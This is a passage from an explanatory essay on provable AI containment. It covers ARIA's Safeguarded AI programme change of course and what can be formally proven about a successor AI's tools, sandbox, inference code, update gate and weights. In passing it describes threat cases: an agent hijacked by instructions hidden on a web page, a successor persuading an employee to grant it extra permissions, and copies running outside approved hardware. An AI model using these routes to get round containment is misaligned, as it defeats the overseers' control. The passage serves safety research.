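Dickson also points out that a user who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot tell whether it concerns the chatbot they are talking to. He concludes that outsiders would need continuous physical inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to accept. A company's own gate can avoid this problem by deriving the theorem from the successor's files, as Necula's host did with the code it received. Regulators and rival companies would still face it, and *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026), the current plan for the ARIA programme, lists it among the open challenges.

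### How the British programme changed course

ARIA's £59 million programme was intended to test the gatekeeper idea in practice. Its original goal was to build an AI controller for something like an electricity grid, with proven safety limits and better performance than the existing system. In 2025 ARIA planned to give a single organisation £18 million to adapt leading AI models for this purpose. Under the plan, the powerful models would stay contained in a secure facility while they produced narrower, guaranteed applications.

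ARIA cancelled this award in November 2025, shortly before it was due to choose a winner. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought companies would soon develop most of the necessary abilities anyway, which made a special team much less valuable. ARIA also cancelled the next round of funding for physical applications such as energy grids. On the programme's page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA says that rapid progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI "might not be made openly available". The programme had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of offering such AI than a general chat service, but companies were already offering it through chat services.

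Ammann then replaced Dalrymple as director. Her May 2026 plan moves the £18 million into tools that AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. She judges that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely, and the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with computer security. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals, sets out an eight-week work cycle. Teams spend six weeks building and verifying a component, an independent team attacks it for a week, and the last week is for review. ARIA has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and the containment of AI agents.

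These events support each side on a different point. Dickson predicted that AI would give little help with serious threats before it became superhuman. Agents have since helped with software and machines, writing enormous proofs and helping to model a desktop processor. There has been no similar progress with models of people, where he saw the main difficulty. Hope for a general agreement to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers has also faded.

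The new plan still depends on AI systems in one respect, because agents will help write the specifications and models, and no kernel can check whether these match people's intentions. Ammann therefore leaves open whether the programme should assume that leading models will stay "reasonably steerable through 2030".

### A successor, part by part

In the gatekeeper workflow, a successor to the powerful AI system needs no proof of its own. It replaces its predecessor inside the containment, and the gatekeeper checks its output as before. The containment has to hold for any AI placed inside it, so the proofs about the containment remain valid after the replacement. AI companies, however, let their systems edit files, use the internet and talk to people. A successor deployed this way has several parts, and the prospects for a proof differ between them.

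| Part | A claim that someone can state precisely | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Tool code | A file survives compression and decompression unchanged | Exists for many programs |
| Sandbox and permissions | The successor can use only what it has permission to use | Exists for an operating-system core, within reach for the layer above |
| Inference code | Every output passes through the required checks | Within reach, but the calculations need a formal model of graphics processors |
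| Update gate | No new version starts before the checker has accepted its proof | Exists for some proof-checking kernels, within reach for the rest |
| Weights | No short prompt makes the model reveal a certain password | Exists for narrow claims about small networks, and honesty lacks a specification |
| Effects on the world | The water in a tank stays within its limits | Exists for small, closed systems, and open surroundings lack a model and a specification |

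**Tool code** is the software that the successor calls on, for example to read a document. Ammann's letter mentions that in 2026 general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file always returns the original. A program that left every file unchanged would satisfy the same theorem, so the theorem guarantees that users lose no data but not that the tool is useful. Tools without an obvious definition of a correct answer, such as a web search, can at least come with proofs that they do not crash or misuse memory.

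**Sandbox and permissions.** ARIA's call for proposals describes a system in which an agent can act only by presenting unforgeable tokens, called capabilities. An agent with a token for one folder can read that folder and nothing else, and it can pass a helper the same permission or a weaker one. The designers assume that an attacker may already control the agent, perhaps through instructions hidden on a web page. The theorem would be that even then the agent can do only what its tokens allow.

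The operating-system core seL4 already uses capabilities and has strong proofs. According to ARIA, verified components of this kind withstood sustained expert attacks in tests that included a crewed helicopter. The remaining piece is a small verified program that manages an agent's access to tools, files, networks and the screen. It would leave many attacks uncovered, since ARIA estimates that only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks purely on code, without phishing, other manipulation of people or tampering with suppliers. A successor could, for example, talk an employee into granting it another token without violating the theorem.

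**Inference code** runs the network and passes on its outputs. ARIA proposes a proof that every reply, tool call or command goes through a fixed series of checks and cannot leave any other way. Companies already sell software that performs such checks, but without this proof. Agents could probably produce the proof soon, because it concerns only the route that data takes through ordinary code. It would hold even if the checks approved every message, so it does not establish that they catch anything.

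It would also be useful to prove that the program computes exactly what the approved weights specify. This requires a formal description of the hardware. Manufacturers often describe a processor's instructions only in hundreds of pages of prose, and some ambiguities are discovered when two chips behave differently. Formally describing a graphics processor would be a large task, but the recent model of a desktop processor suggests that it is feasible.

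**The update gate** decides whether the successor may start a later version. Its kernel is the part closest to completion. Existing kernels include con-leche, for Lean, and Candle, a verified kernel for the proof assistant HOL Light. A verified compiler translated Candle into machine code, a step that remains a weak point for con-leche. However, HOL Light's logic is simpler than Lean's. ARIA is looking for equally strong proofs about kernels that handle richer logics and are fast enough for everyday use.

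The gate around the kernel needs a theorem that nothing runs unchecked, and the Löbian obstacle does not prevent proving it. Capabilities offer a possible way to prove it. If only the gate holds the token for starting programs, it is enough to prove that the gate uses the token only after a successful check. The theorem would not cover a copy of the successor on someone else's computer. Tegmark and Omohundro's chips might help with this because they could block their own use outside an approved location.

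The weights can change without affecting the proofs about the other parts, so a company that retrains its model every few months doesn't have to prove everything again. But the gate would have to rely on tests to tell a malicious network from a well-meaning one.

Whether a proof can cover a successor's **effects on the world** depends on the successor's job. A proof can cover a successor that runs pumps, as long as the proof's model of the plant is right. Programming is another favourable case. One example in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper is an AI system that translates programs from C into Rust. The specification is that the new program behaves like the old one and lacks certain security flaws. The world model only has to describe the possible inputs and what an attacker can do. So if a successor writes the tool code, sandbox or gate for the next generation, its work can come with proofs.

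Much of the work of building an AI system is choosing training data, deciding which behaviour to reward and judging whether the result is good enough. These choices shape the next network's weights, and nobody can yet write a specification that separates the good choices from the bad.
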